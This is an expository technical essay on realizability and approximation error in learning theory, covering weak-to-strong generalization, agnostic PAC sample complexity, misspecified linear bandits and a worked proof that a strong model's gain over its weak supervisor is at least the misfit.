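# Realizability and approximation error in learning from weak supervision

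## What it means for a target to lie in a hypothesis class

In machine learning theory, a learning problem is realizable when the rule to learn is one of the functions that the model can express. With enough data, a straight-line model can learn a straight-line relationship exactly, but it can only approximate a curved one. Many theorems about learning assume realizability, including the best-known theorem on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, errors included, and becomes more accurate than the weaker model. In practice, the true rule usually lies slightly outside the set of functions the model can express, so it matters how these guarantees change when the distance is small but not zero.

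The input distribution P gives the probability of each input x. The target function f* gives the correct output for each input. A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. Squared loss, (prediction − truth)², is usual for numbers, and 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, is usual for categories. The average loss of a function over P is its error, or risk. The hypothesis class V is the set of functions that the model can output after training, and the best-in-class function is the member of V with the lowest error.

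Squared loss makes much of the theory easy to picture geometrically. The mean squared difference between two functions, d(f, g) = E[(f(x) − g(x))²] with x drawn from P, behaves like a squared distance between two points. The best-in-class function is then the point of V nearest to f*, called the projection of f* onto V.

### Definitions of realizability

The assumption that the target lies in the hypothesis class dates from the start of modern learning theory. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, called a class X of programs learnable if some polynomial-time algorithm succeeds for every program f in X and every distribution over the inputs on which f outputs 1. The algorithm succeeds if, with high probability, it outputs a program g that never outputs 1 where f does not and almost always outputs 1 where f does. Both f and g come from X, so the definition does not cover targets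 outside the class. Valiant did not name this restriction, but called it a "crucial and controversial question" whether propositional logic, the language of the paper's programs, is adequate for representing knowledge in practical systems. The name came later, and *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) describes the original formulation as "now called *realizable* learning".

Textbooks often state a slightly weaker condition than membership. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) define realizability as the assumption that some hypothesis in the class has zero true error under the distribution and labelling function. This does not imply that the target is in the class, because a hypothesis may agree with the target wherever inputs occur and differ from it elsewhere.

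Suppose the target is x + a·x², with a nonzero, and the hypotheses are the straight lines b + c·x. No line equals the target, but for any distribution on two points, some line has zero error. For example, if the only inputs are −1 and 1, the line x + a matches the target at both. If the only inputs are 0 and 1, the line (1 + a)·x matches it at both.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, points out that the two readings differ in the order of their quantifiers. One requires that for every target and every distribution some hypothesis has zero error, so the hypothesis may change with the distribution, as the line did above. The other requires a single hypothesis per target that has zero error under all distributions. Under this stronger requirement the target must belong to the hypothesis class H, because if the hypothesis disagreed with the target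 at even one input, a distribution concentrated on that input would give it positive error. Diochnos therefore defines realizability for a family of possible targets, the concept class C, as C ⊆ H. This definition covers every target in C, whereas the weak-to-strong theorems concern one target and one distribution.

In an infinite class, hypotheses can come arbitrarily close to zero error without any of them reaching it. Tsir Cohen, Hanneke and Kontorovich (2026), in *Realizable Bayes-Consistency for General Metric Losses*, call the problem strictly realizable if some hypothesis attains zero error and non-strictly realizable if the infimum of the errors is zero. Their example uses functions on the positive integers that are nonzero at only finitely many points. Let the target be g(k) = k, let the integer k occur with probability proportional to 1/k³, and measure error by absolute difference.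 The hypothesis that equals g up to N and 0 beyond it has error proportional to the sum of 1/k² over k > N. This error shrinks to zero as N grows, but g is not in the class because it has infinitely many nonzero values. The two notions coincide when the parameters range over a compact set and the outputs vary continuously with them, as in neural networks with bounded weights.

These differences matter little for most of what follows. Two functions that differ only on inputs of probability zero have a mean squared distance of zero, so zero error on P is equivalent to membership in V. If V consists of all linear combinations of finitely many fixed features, some member always attains the minimum error. "Realizable" can then mean that f* belongs to V, up to inputs of probability zero.

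### The approximation distance ε

The natural measure of how far f* is from V is the smallest error of any function in V, ε = min_{f ∈ V} d(f, f*). Realizability is the case ε = 0. Because ε is a mean squared difference, its square root is in the units of the output.

The curved target can be worked through by hand. Let x be uniform on [−1, 1], let the target be x + a·x², and let V be all lines b + c·x, intercept included. The averages needed are E[x] = 0, E[x²] = 1/3, E[x³] = 0 and E[x⁴] = 1/5. The difference between target and line is (1 − c)·x + (a·x² − b). Squaring it and taking the average, the cross term vanishes, since it contains only odd powers of x, and what remains is

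(1 − c)²/3 + a²/5 − 2ab/3 + b².

The minimum is at c = 1 and b = a/3. So the best-in-class function is x + a/3, and

ε = a²/5 − a²/9 = 4a²/45.

With a = 0.3 this gives ε = 0.008 and √ε ≈ 0.089. Although ε looks negligible, √ε is about 15% of the target's root-mean-square size, which is 0.59. Some bounds contain ε and others contain √ε, and the difference is large when ε is small. Halving the curvature a divides ε by four but √ε only by two.

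The distance depends on the target, the class and the input distribution. Without the intercept, V contains only lines through the origin, and ε rises to a²/5, or 0.018 for a = 0.3. Adding x² as a feature reduces ε to zero. With the original lines but x ranging over [−r, r], ε becomes 4a²r⁴/45, so halving the range of inputs divides ε by sixteen. A model can be very nearly realizable on the data its developers tested and much less so on a wider range of inputs, even if neither the model nor the target changes.

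In the PAC literature, ε usually stands for the accuracy that the learner must reach, which more data can make as small as one likes. Here, ε is a property of the problem, and data have no effect on it. Both meanings apply to what Diochnos describes as ε-covers, hypothesis classes that deliberately leave out some possible targets but contain, for each omitted target, a hypothesis within the required accuracy. Realizability fails for such a class, but learning to that accuracy is still possible.

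### Four sources of error

A trained model can be wrong for reasons unrelated to its class. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best possible predictor, into three parts. Approximation error is how much worse the best function in the class does than the best possible predictor. Estimation error comes from choosing a hypothesis using a finite sample instead of the full distribution. Optimization error comes from stopping the training algorithm before it reaches the exact minimum on that sample. Researchers still use this split for neural networks, for instance in the survey *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026).

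Label noise is a fourth source of error, because even the best predictor errs if identical inputs can have different labels. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's running example, a learner predicts whether a papaya is tasty from its colour and softness, but two papayas of the same colour and softness may well taste different. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) lists this irreducible error, the Bayes risk, separately from approximation error. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David instead include it in the approximation error, and note that other writers subtract it.

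Suppose the labels in the curved example are the target plus independent noise with mean zero and variance 0.04, and a = 0.3. The best line then has a mean squared error of 0.048 against the noisy labels, of which 0.04 is noise and 0.008 is ε. Collecting more data brings the fitted line closer to the best line but removes neither part of this error. Including x² as a feature would remove the 0.008 but add a coefficient to estimate.

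Realizability rules out approximation error but not estimation error or optimization error. Whether it also rules out noise depends on the definition. If realizability means that some hypothesis has zero error on the observed labels, there can be no noise, because no function can assign two different labels to one input. If it means only that the target function is in the class, noise is allowed. Diochnos uses the second definition and allows noise, assuming that the true concept is in the hypothesis class and that a random process then flips each label with some probability below one half.

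Realizability is a strong assumption. Bottou and Bousquet introduce the best-in-class function because the optimal function is "unlikely to belong" to the chosen family, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David doubt that any rectangle in the space of colour and hardness fully determines which papayas are tasty. A larger class is more likely to contain the target, but it tends to raise the estimation error. Agnostic learning, the standard alternative, drops the assumption and compares the learner with the best-in-class function instead of with a predictor that makes no errors.

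### Weak-to-strong training

So far the labels have been true, apart from any random noise. In weak-to-strong training, they come from another model. The subject took its present form in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI. They worried that developers rely on human judgements of model behaviour to steer models, and that humans will not be able to reliably judge what much more capable models do, such as writing a million lines of complicated code. Since such models did not yet exist, the team proposed studying an analogy in which a small model takes the place of the human supervisor.

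They first fine-tune a small model on true labels and use its predictions on held-out examples as weak labels. They then fine-tune a larger model on these weak labels. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels to measure the strong ceiling, which is the performance the larger model can reach with good supervision. The model trained on weak labels might learn to imitate the small model, including its mistakes. The hope is that it already represents the task well from its earlier training, so the weak labels only need to identify the task. In the experiments, the larger models outperformed their weak supervisors but generally stayed below the ceiling.

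In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) describe each model as a representation, which maps an input to a list of features, followed by a head, which maps those features to an output. Earlier training has fixed the strong model's representation h_s, and fine-tuning chooses only the head, from a set F_s, typically the linear functions. The strong model's hypothesis class is therefore V = {f∘h_s : f in F_s}, the set of functions obtained by applying each allowed head to the same features. If F_s is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, then so is V.

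The weak model is some function w. With unlimited weak labels and perfect optimization, the strong model becomes the member s of V that minimizes d(s, w), which is the projection of w onto V. Training involves the target only through w. Two quantities describe the outcome:

- The misfit is d(s, w), the strong model's remaining disagreement with the labels it learned from.
- The gain is d(w, f*) − d(s, f*), the weak model's error on the target minus the strong model's.

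Measuring the misfit takes only the two models and some unlabelled inputs, while measuring the gain also requires the true labels. The misfit is the approximation distance from the weak model to V, just as ε is the approximation distance from the target to V.

The errors of a weak model are a fixed function of the input, unlike the noise in the previous section. That noise has mean zero, so it does not change the best line, and its effect averages out with enough data. If the target is x and the weak model outputs x + 0.3·x², then by the calculation above, a strong model restricted to lines will converge to x + 0.1 rather than x, however many weak labels it is trained on. Burns and colleagues draw the same contrast, describing the errors of weak supervision as dependent on the instance and much harder to address than uniform label noise.

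The framework simplifies what developers do. It treats V as a fixed set of heads on fixed features, which matches the common practice of fine-tuning only the last layer, but full fine-tuning also changes the features. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) covers linear learners and excludes nonlinear fine-tuning because the trained model would no longer depend linearly on its labels.

### Three memberships

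Three conditions are easy to confuse here. The target may lie in the strong model's class, the target may lie in the weak model's class, or the weak model may lie in the strong model's class. Only the first is realizability in the weak-to-strong theorems. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025), which extends the theory to classification, lists it as a numbered condition requiring that some allowed head, applied to the strong model's features, equals the target.

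The target lies in the strong model's hypothesis class if some head in F_s, applied to the model's own features, gives the same output as the target on every input. Charikar and colleagues describe the target as a head f applied to an ideal representation h of the data, and they do not require f to be in F_s. The true rule may be a complicated function of features quite different from the strong model's.

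The running example can separate the three cases. In each row below, x is uniform on [−1, 1], the strong model's class is all lines with intercept, and exactly one membership holds. The weak model's class is all multiples of x + 0.3·x² in the first two rows and all multiples of x in the last row.

| Target | Weak model | Membership that holds | Strong model after training | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
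| x | x + 0.3·x² | target in strong class | x + 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| x + 0.3·x² | x + 0.3·x² | target in weak class | x + 0.1 | 0.008 | −0.008 |
| x + 0.3·x² | x | weak model in strong class | x | 0 | 0 |

When the target is x, the weak model's error is 0.3·x², with mean square 0.018. The strong model can only fit straight lines, so it drops the curved part of that error and keeps the constant part, 0.1, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.01. Charikar and colleagues proved that the gain is at least the misfit in the realizable case, and here the two are equal. The strong model's error is still above the lowest it could reach, which here is zero.

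When the target is the curve itself, the weak model is perfect, and the strong model only adds error because it cannot represent the curve. The strong model ends up at x + 0.1, the best function in its class, but is still worse than its supervisor. Li and Cai treat beating one's supervisor and matching a model trained on clean labels as separate benchmarks, neither of which implies the other, and these two rows show why. They also show how much the gain depends on realizability, since changing only the target reverses the gain's sign while the weak labels, the trained strong model and the misfit stay the same.

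When the weak model is a line, the strong model can copy it exactly. Projecting a member of V onto V returns the same member, so misfit and gain are both zero for any target, even one in the strong class. This is the extreme case of the imitation that Burns and colleagues worried about. In most real cases, the weak model's errors lie partly inside the strong class and partly outside it. The strong model reproduces the part it can represent and may filter out the rest.

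## Learning from true labels when no hypothesis is exact

If no function in V matches the target, even unlimited correct labels cannot bring the error to zero. Agnostic guarantees therefore compare the learner's error with that of the best function in V.

### Agnostic learning

The term "agnostic" for this kind of guarantee comes from *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* by Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994). They chose it because the designer of a learning algorithm may know nothing about the target in advance. They saw the strong assumptions about the target in Valiant's model as a major limitation, since practitioners often assume little about it and search a limited set of functions for the best approximation.

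Their definition extends a model by David Haussler and involves two classes. The learner picks its output from the hypothesis class, while a "touchstone" class sets the standard. For any accuracy α and failure probability δ, the learner must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a function h with

error(h) < opt + α,

where opt is the lowest error in the touchstone class. The number of examples may grow only polynomially in 1/α and 1/δ. If both classes are V, the learner has to come within α of the best-in-class error. In the realizable case opt is zero, and the condition becomes the familiar one that the error is below α.

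Haussler had studied how many examples such learning needs. Kearns and colleagues studied computing time, and their results were mostly discouraging. Suppose each of m labelled examples has probability 1/m, and an agnostic learner is run with an accuracy finer than 1/m. Errors on this distribution come in multiples of 1/m, so the learner has to return a function that disagrees with as few of the examples as possible. A fast agnostic learner would therefore solve this minimization problem exactly and quickly, which earlier work suggested is possible only for very limited classes. The difficulty arises even for simple conjunctions ("A and B and not C"), which are easy to learn when one of them fits the data perfectly. The results below mostly concern the number of examples, not computing time.

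### Sample sizes with and without realizability

For problems with two categories, the usual measure of the size of V is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that functions in V can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split some sets of three points in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. A classifier that thresholds a weighted sum of k fixed features plus an intercept has VC dimension at most k + 1. Here d alone denotes the VC dimension, while d(f, g) still denotes the distance.

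*Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives the known rates for the excess error, which is the error beyond that of the best-in-class function. With n examples, the best possible learner has an excess error of about d/n in the realizable case and about √(d/n) in general, ignoring constant factors and a term that depends on δ. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) gives the same results as sample sizes. An excess error of α takes about d/α examples in the realizable case and d/α² in general. For d = 100 and α = 0.01, that is about 10,000 examples in the realizable case and a million in general.

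Comparing two hypotheses explains most of the difference. Let τ be the best-in-class error under 0–1 loss, and let a rival hypothesis have error τ + α. Wherever the best hypothesis and the rival disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most a fraction 2τ + α of inputs. Only those inputs help to tell them apart. On n examples, the difference between their mistake rates averages α, with a standard deviation of at most √((2τ + α)/n). The sample reliably shows that the rival is worse once α is larger than this. If τ = 0, α only has to exceed about 1/n, because the best hypothesis never errs and a single mistake rules the rival out. If τ is much larger than α, α has to exceed about √(2τ/n).

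For a whole class, d takes the place of the 1, and one bound covers both cases:

error ≤ τ + √(τd/n) + d/n, up to constants on the last two terms.

At τ = 0, the middle term disappears and the realizable rate remains. At a fixed τ such as 1/4, the middle term dominates and gives the general √(d/n) rate. The table sets the constants to 1 and d to 100.

| Best-in-class error τ | Excess error, n = 10,000 | Excess error, n = 1,000,000 | Reduction from 100 times the data |
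|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | 100-fold |
| 0.001 | 0.0132 | 0.0004 | 32-fold |
| 0.25 | 0.0600 | 0.0051 | 12-fold |

With 10,000 examples, a class whose best hypothesis errs on one input in a thousand is almost as good as an exact class, but with a million examples its excess error is four times that of the exact class. The gap becomes significant when τ is about d/n, so whether a problem is nearly realizable depends on how much data the learner has.

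The bound grows continuously as τ increases from zero. Its middle term is the geometric mean of τ and d/n, so it never exceeds the larger of the two, and the whole bound is at most 1.5·(τ + d/n). The bound treats mistakes due to approximation and label noise alike, since both count towards τ. The worst case includes noisy distributions, so a problem with correct labels can be easier than the general rate implies.

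How much the rate worsens without realizability also depends on the loss function. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, study probabilistic predictors scored by log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. They find that a learner's worst-case excess loss over the best-fitting model in the class is roughly the same whether the data come from the class or from a broader family that contains it. The total loss still includes the distance from the truth to the class.

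### Learners for small τ

The most natural learner is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which returns the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on the training data. In the general case it attains the best rate. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) recounts how the early bounds of Vapnik and Chervonenkis and of Haussler had an extra logarithmic factor, which Talagrand removed in 1994. But in the realizable case, ERM can be worse than the best learner by a factor of about ln(n/d). Every proper learner, meaning one whose output always belongs to V, has the same weakness on some problems. In 2016, Hanneke found an improper learner that attains d/n.

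So ERM is optimal for the harder problem and suboptimal for the easier one. The reason is that a rate of √(d/n) for all distributions leaves a learner free to do worse than necessary when τ is small. Hanneke and colleagues removed this slack by treating τ as a parameter of the problem. The bound for ERM then becomes

τ + √(τ·d·ln(1/τ)/n) + d·ln(n/d)/n,

again up to constants. They proved that no proper learner can avoid the additional factor √ln(1/τ) in the middle term, for τ between about d·ln(n/d)/n and a constant. At τ = 0.001 the factor is 2.6.

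The proof uses about d/τ inputs, all with the label 1, and a class of functions that each output −1 on exactly d of them. Each function's error is therefore the total probability of the d inputs where it outputs −1. A proper learner has to work out from a limited sample which inputs are rarest, while an improper learner can output 1 everywhere and make no mistakes.

Hanneke and colleagues also gave an improper algorithm that avoids the factor. It searches for two hypotheses that are both close to the best but disagree with each other fairly often. Where they disagree, one of them must be wrong, so the error they share on the remaining inputs is less than τ. The algorithm repeats this search on the inputs where the pair agrees, until the best remaining error is small enough for ERM to handle. It then trains one classifier for inputs on which every pair agrees and another for the rest, which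 are only about a fraction τ of all inputs. However, the last term of the bound gains a factor of ln⁵(n/d). For d = 100 and a million examples, that term alone is more than 6 with its constant set to 1, so the bound is useless, since an error rate can't exceed 1. The result is optimal only once τ is well above d/n.

Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas (2025), in *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime*, studied the case where τ is about d/n or less. Their learner combines several ERM classifiers and has an error of at most c·τ plus the optimal √(τd/n) and d/n terms, with c at most 2.1. When τ is below d/n, having c above 1 only increases the constant on the d/n term. When τ = 0.25, however, 2.1·τ is 0.525, which is higher than the error rate of random guessing. They left open whether c could be 1.

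Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, gave a learner that attains an error of τ + √(τd/n) + d/n at every τ, up to constants on the last two terms. A matching lower bound shows that no learner can do better in general. The learner is improper and does not need to know τ.

Their argument starts with a simpler task, predicting one hidden label from n inputs and the other n − 1 labels. Each possible labelling of the inputs is a corner of an n-dimensional cube. Hiding one label leaves two possible corners, joined by an edge, so a prediction rule draws an arrow on every edge towards the labelling it predicts. If each label is hidden in turn, the number of mistakes equals the number of arrows that leave the true corner. Mathiasen and colleagues proved that some arrangement of arrows keeps this number below m + 120·√(dm) + 7202·d at every corner, where m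 is the number of mistakes the best hypothesis makes on that labelling. Dividing by n gives the bound in terms of τ, and an averaging step then extends it to new inputs.

The constant in the final theorem is 2·10⁸, so with d = 100 the bound falls below 1 only with more than 20 billion examples. The theorem settles how the error scales with τ, d and n, but it gives no usable estimate of the error for a particular dataset.

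### When a small distance is expensive

All these guarantees concern the average error on inputs from the training distribution. A small distance can be far more harmful when the learner uses its predictions to choose inputs.

In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly picks an action, observes its reward and tries to find the best action. In a linear bandit, each action has a vector of features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them; d now denotes the number of features. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) notes that bandit theorists commonly accept realizability as a mild assumption even though it is "never true in practice". The most common relaxation assumes that some weighted sum is within a fixed distance ε∞ of the true reward at every action. This distance is in the units of the reward, unlike the mean squared distance ε, which is at most ε∞².

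Du, Kakade and colleagues found in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) that a good approximation of this kind can be nearly useless. In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019), Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz adapted the argument to bandits, where it is easiest to follow.

Suppose one of k actions has reward 1 and all the others have reward 0. Without further information, the learner has to try about half of the actions on average. Suppose also that each action has a feature vector of length 1, and that the inner product of any two is at most ε∞ in absolute value. About exp(d·ε∞²/8) such vectors fit in d dimensions. If the weights equal the feature vector of the rewarding action, the weighted sum of features is exactly 1 for that action and within ε∞ of 0 for every other, so it matches every reward to within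 ε∞. Such weights exist whichever action has the reward, so the features don't help the learner find it, and the learner still has to try the actions one by one.

Du and colleagues built the reinforcement learning version from a binary tree, in which the learner makes a series of two-way choices and only one final state has a reward. With H levels, finding that state takes on the order of 2^H attempts, even if the learner knows exactly where each choice leads. Nearly perpendicular features can approximate the future reward of every strategy to within an error of order √(H/d) without making the search any easier. Random feature vectors almost always have this property.

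Lattimore and colleagues also showed how much the learner can achieve by trying relatively few actions. It tries about 4d·ln(ln d) + 16 well-chosen actions, regardless of the total number, and fits the weights by least squares. Its prediction for any other action is then a weighted sum of the observed rewards. Each observation can deviate from linearity by ε∞, and in the worst case these deviations all push the prediction in the same direction. For a good choice of actions, the sizes of the weights in this sum add up to at most √(2d), so the prediction is off by at most ε∞·(1 + √(2d)). With 50 features and ε∞ = 0.01, the learner tries fewer than 300 actions, every prediction is within 0.11 of the truth, and the action it picks is at most 0.22 worse than the best.

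For some sets of features, much greater accuracy requires far more trials. To get within Δ of the best reward, the learner needs at least ½·exp((d − 1)·ε∞²/(8Δ²)) trials. If Δ is ε∞·√d, the exponent is about 1/8 and the bound is less than one trial. If Δ is 2ε∞ and d is 1,000, the bound is about 18 trillion trials.

Du and colleagues describe their result as an exponential separation between perfect and good-but-imperfect features, because earlier work had shown that perfect features allow efficient learning when actions have predictable effects. Small errors can still be tolerable. The error bound of Lattimore and colleagues shrinks to zero along with ε∞, and difficulties arise when ε∞ is no longer small compared with 1/√d. The bound is weaker for longer tasks. With a simulator that can start from any state, the bound for reinforcement learning is of order ε∞·√d/(1 − γ)², where γ is the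 factor by which each step discounts future rewards. For γ = 0.99, dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies the error by 10,000.

Some kinds of structure in the problem reduce the amplification. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (2024) reports that when rewards depend on only a few of the features, bandit algorithms can predict every reward to within 2ε∞. The factor of 2 is unavoidable in that setting, but it does not grow with d. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) studies smooth nonlinear rewards. In its online setting, the misspecification term in the bound loses its dimension-like factor if the learner can approximate the rewards separately on small regions.

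### The choice of distance

The factor √d does not appear in ordinary supervised learning. Lattimore and colleagues point out that if the actions are sampled from a fixed distribution, least squares has a mean squared error of about d/n + ε∞². In the example with one rewarding action among k, a learner that predicts 0 everywhere has a mean squared error of only 1/k under the uniform distribution, even though its predictions do not identify the rewarding action.

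A third measure, between the average and the worst case, is the probability p that a network's output is off by more than a threshold t, which Madhow and Wang (2026) use in *Deep lifts*. If the network and the target function both stay between −F and F, their mean squared difference is at most t² + 4F²·p. With F = 1, t = 0.01 and p = 0.001, this bound is 0.0041, of which 0.004 comes from the rare large errors.

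The table compares the measures on two examples. The first is the curve x + 0.3·x² from the previous section, approximated by its best line, x + 0.1. In the second, only one of a million equally likely actions has a reward of 1, and the prediction is 0 for every action.

| Measure | Curve and line | Single reward and zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared difference | 0.008 | 0.000001 |
| Largest difference | 0.2 | 1 |
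| Share of inputs off by more than 0.1 | 18% | 0.0001% |

The choice of measure also changes which function is best in class. The line x + 0.15 minimizes the largest difference from the curve, at 0.15, but its mean squared difference, 0.0105, is higher than that of x + 0.1.

Madhow and Wang's measure is useful when a few training labels are wrong and the network fits them anyway. In their proof for this case, they construct a network that fits each corrupted label with a narrow spike and follows the true function elsewhere. The spikes can make the largest difference between the network and the true function enormous while affecting very few inputs.

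A small average distance is enough if the learner's choices do not change the distribution of inputs too much. If no input becomes more than C times as likely as it was under P, the mean squared distance grows by at most a factor of C. Du and colleagues note that several guarantees for reinforcement learning depend on a bound of this type, called a concentrability coefficient, and that assuming it is finite is quite limiting. A learner that switches from sampling k actions evenly to always taking one of them makes that action k times as likely, so C = k. In the single-reward example, the mean squared error then rises from 1/k to 1 if the learner settles on the rewarding action while still predicting 0 for it.

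## A target inside the class: the gain is at least the misfit

A strong model trained on weak labels can converge to the wrong function even when its class contains the target. Charikar and colleagues proved that it still improves on the weak model by at least the misfit. Burns and colleagues had already seen signs that disagreement with the supervisor can be beneficial. In their experiments, larger student models agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to imitate those errors.

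The theorem has four assumptions:

- The loss is squared error, averaged over the input distribution P.
- The set of heads F_s is convex, which makes the class V convex too.
- The target f* belongs to V.
- The strong model s is the member of V with the smallest distance d(s, w) to the weak model w.

Under these assumptions,

d(s, f*) ≤ d(w, f*) − d(s, w).

This is the same as a gain of at least the misfit. The weak model can come from any training procedure and have any pattern of errors. A developer who could be sure of the assumptions would know a minimum improvement without any true labels, since measuring the misfit doesn't require them. The misfit would also be a lower bound on the weak model's error, because the strong model's error can't be negative.

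### The proof

Training on unlimited weak labels makes s the projection of w onto V. The proof shows that, for any g in V, the angle at s between the directions to w and g is at least 90 degrees, and then applies the Pythagorean inequality.

1. For any t between 0 and 1, let g_t = (1 − t)·s + t·g, a point on the line from s to g. It is a weighted average of two members of V, so it also belongs to V. The proof uses convexity only here.
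2. No member of V is closer to w than s, so d(g_t, w) ≥ d(s, w). Expanding the square on the left gives d(s, w) + 2t·E[(g − s)(s − w)] + t²·d(s, g). Subtracting d(s, w) from both sides and dividing by t leaves 2·E[(g − s)(s − w)] + t·d(s, g) ≥ 0. As t shrinks to zero, the last term vanishes, so E[(g − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0.
3. Writing g − w as (g − s) + (s − w) and squaring gives d(w, g) = d(s, g) + d(s, w) + 2·E[(g − s)(s − w)]. By step 2 the last term is not negative, so d(w, g) ≥ d(s, g) + d(s, w).
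4. The target belongs to V, so g can be f*. The proof uses realizability only here. The result is d(w, f*) ≥ d(s, f*) + d(s, w), which rearranges to the theorem.

Step 2, the statement about the angle, holds because if the angle were acute, a small step from s towards g would bring the strong model closer to w, and s would not be the nearest point. When the angle at s is right or obtuse, the squares of the two shorter sides of the triangle add up to at most the square of the longest side, with equality for a right angle. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) states this inequality as the Pythagorean theorem for projections onto convex sets. Mulgund and Pabbaraju use a version of it for Bregman divergences to extend the result to other losses.

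The first three steps hold for any target. Unless the misfit is zero, the strong model is closer than the weak model to every member of V, including the best-in-class function, even if f* is outside V. Only the last step, which applies this result to f* itself, requires f* to be in V. Charikar and colleagues' second theorem covers targets outside V by adding an error term of order √ε.

Setting g = f* in step 3 also gives the exact difference between gain and misfit:

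gain = misfit + 2·E[(f* − s)(s − w)].

If V contains all linear combinations of its members, as it does for linear heads, the line in step 1 can extend in both directions from s. Taking t negative then shows that the expectation is also at most zero, so it is zero and the gain equals the misfit. Li and Cai obtain the same equality as a special case of an exact formula for linear learners.

The argument requires V to be convex. Suppose V contains only two functions, the constants 1 and −0.5, the target is the constant 1, and the weak model always outputs 0.2. The problem is realizable, but the weak model is closer to −0.5 (squared distance 0.49) than to 1 (0.64), so training selects −0.5. The error rises from 0.64 for the weak model to 2.25 for the strong model, so the gain is −1.61 while the misfit is 0.49. If V also contained every constant between −0.5 and 1, the strong model would output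 0.2, and the gain and misfit would both be zero.

Exact minimization matters less. Mulgund and Pabbaraju show that their version of the inequality still holds, up to a small error, when the strong model only comes close to the minimum. For squared loss, step 3 shows how small. If a trained model in V has a misfit at most η above the minimum, setting g equal to that model shows that its squared distance from s is at most η. An excess misfit of 0.0001 therefore moves the strong model by at most 0.01 in root-mean-square terms. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, argue that it is unclear why fine-tuning should lead to the projection at all. The assumption that it does is reasonable when developers train only a linear head under squared loss, because every local minimum is then a global one. It is much harder to justify when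 they fine-tune the whole network.

### A two-coordinate example

Let each input consist of two independent fair coin flips, u and v, each equal to 1 or −1. The function a·u + b·v corresponds to the point (a, b) in the plane, and the mean squared difference between two such functions is the squared distance between their points.

Let the target be u = (1, 0), and let the strong model's class be all multiples of u, which form the first axis. The weak model is 0.6·u + 0.5·v = (0.6, 0.5), where v = (0, 1). It gives too little weight to u and some weight to v, which is irrelevant to the target.

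The nearest point on the first axis is (0.6, 0), so the strong model learns 0.6·u. The weak model's error is 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41, and the strong model's is 0.4² = 0.16. The gain is therefore 0.25, which equals the misfit, 0.5². The strong model cannot express a response to v, so it drops that part of the weak model's error, but it can express the too-small weight on u and copies it.

This improvement is an average, and the strong model is worse than the weak model on half of the inputs. The strong model is always off by 0.4. The weak model is off by only 0.1 when u and v are equal, because its two mistakes nearly cancel, and by 0.9 when u and v differ, because the mistakes add up. The theorem allows this because every quantity in it is an average over P.

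The gain depends on both the size and the direction of the weak model's error. The three weak models below are equally accurate.

| Weak model | Weak model's error | Strong model after training | Misfit and gain | Strong model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.36, 0) | 0.41 | (0.36, 0) | 0 | 0.41 |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.41 | (0.6, 0) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| (1, 0.64) | 0.41 | (1, 0) | 0.41 | 0 |

Burns and colleagues saw a similar pattern in initial classification experiments with different types of supervisor error. The strong model generalized better when the errors were harder for it to imitate. Charikar and colleagues point out that in their setting any misfit is "in the correct direction", so all of it counts towards the gain. The type of error affects the size of the misfit, but a given misfit guarantees the same minimum gain whatever errors produced it.

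The gain can exceed the misfit when the convex class is not a full line. Suppose the strong model's head must give u a weight of at least 0.8. The nearest allowed point to (0.6, 0.5) is then (0.8, 0), which has an error of 0.04. The misfit rises to 0.29 and the gain to 0.37. The target satisfies this restriction, which removes part of an error that the strong model would otherwise have copied.

### Tests with a known target

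Charikar and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial tasks for which they knew the target. A randomly initialized five-layer network served as the ideal representation, turning 8 input numbers into 16 features, and each task was a random linear function of those features. To make the problem realizable, they gave the strong model the same network as its representation, so they only had to fit the 16 weights of a linear head during fine-tuning. The weak model's representation was a two-layer network, which they trained on 10 other tasks with 2,000 examples each.

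They then drew 100 new tasks. For each one, they fitted the weak model's head to 2,000 correctly labelled inputs, used the weak model to label another 2,000 inputs, and fitted the strong model's head to these weak labels. Finally, they estimated the two models' errors and the misfit on fresh samples of 2,000 inputs.

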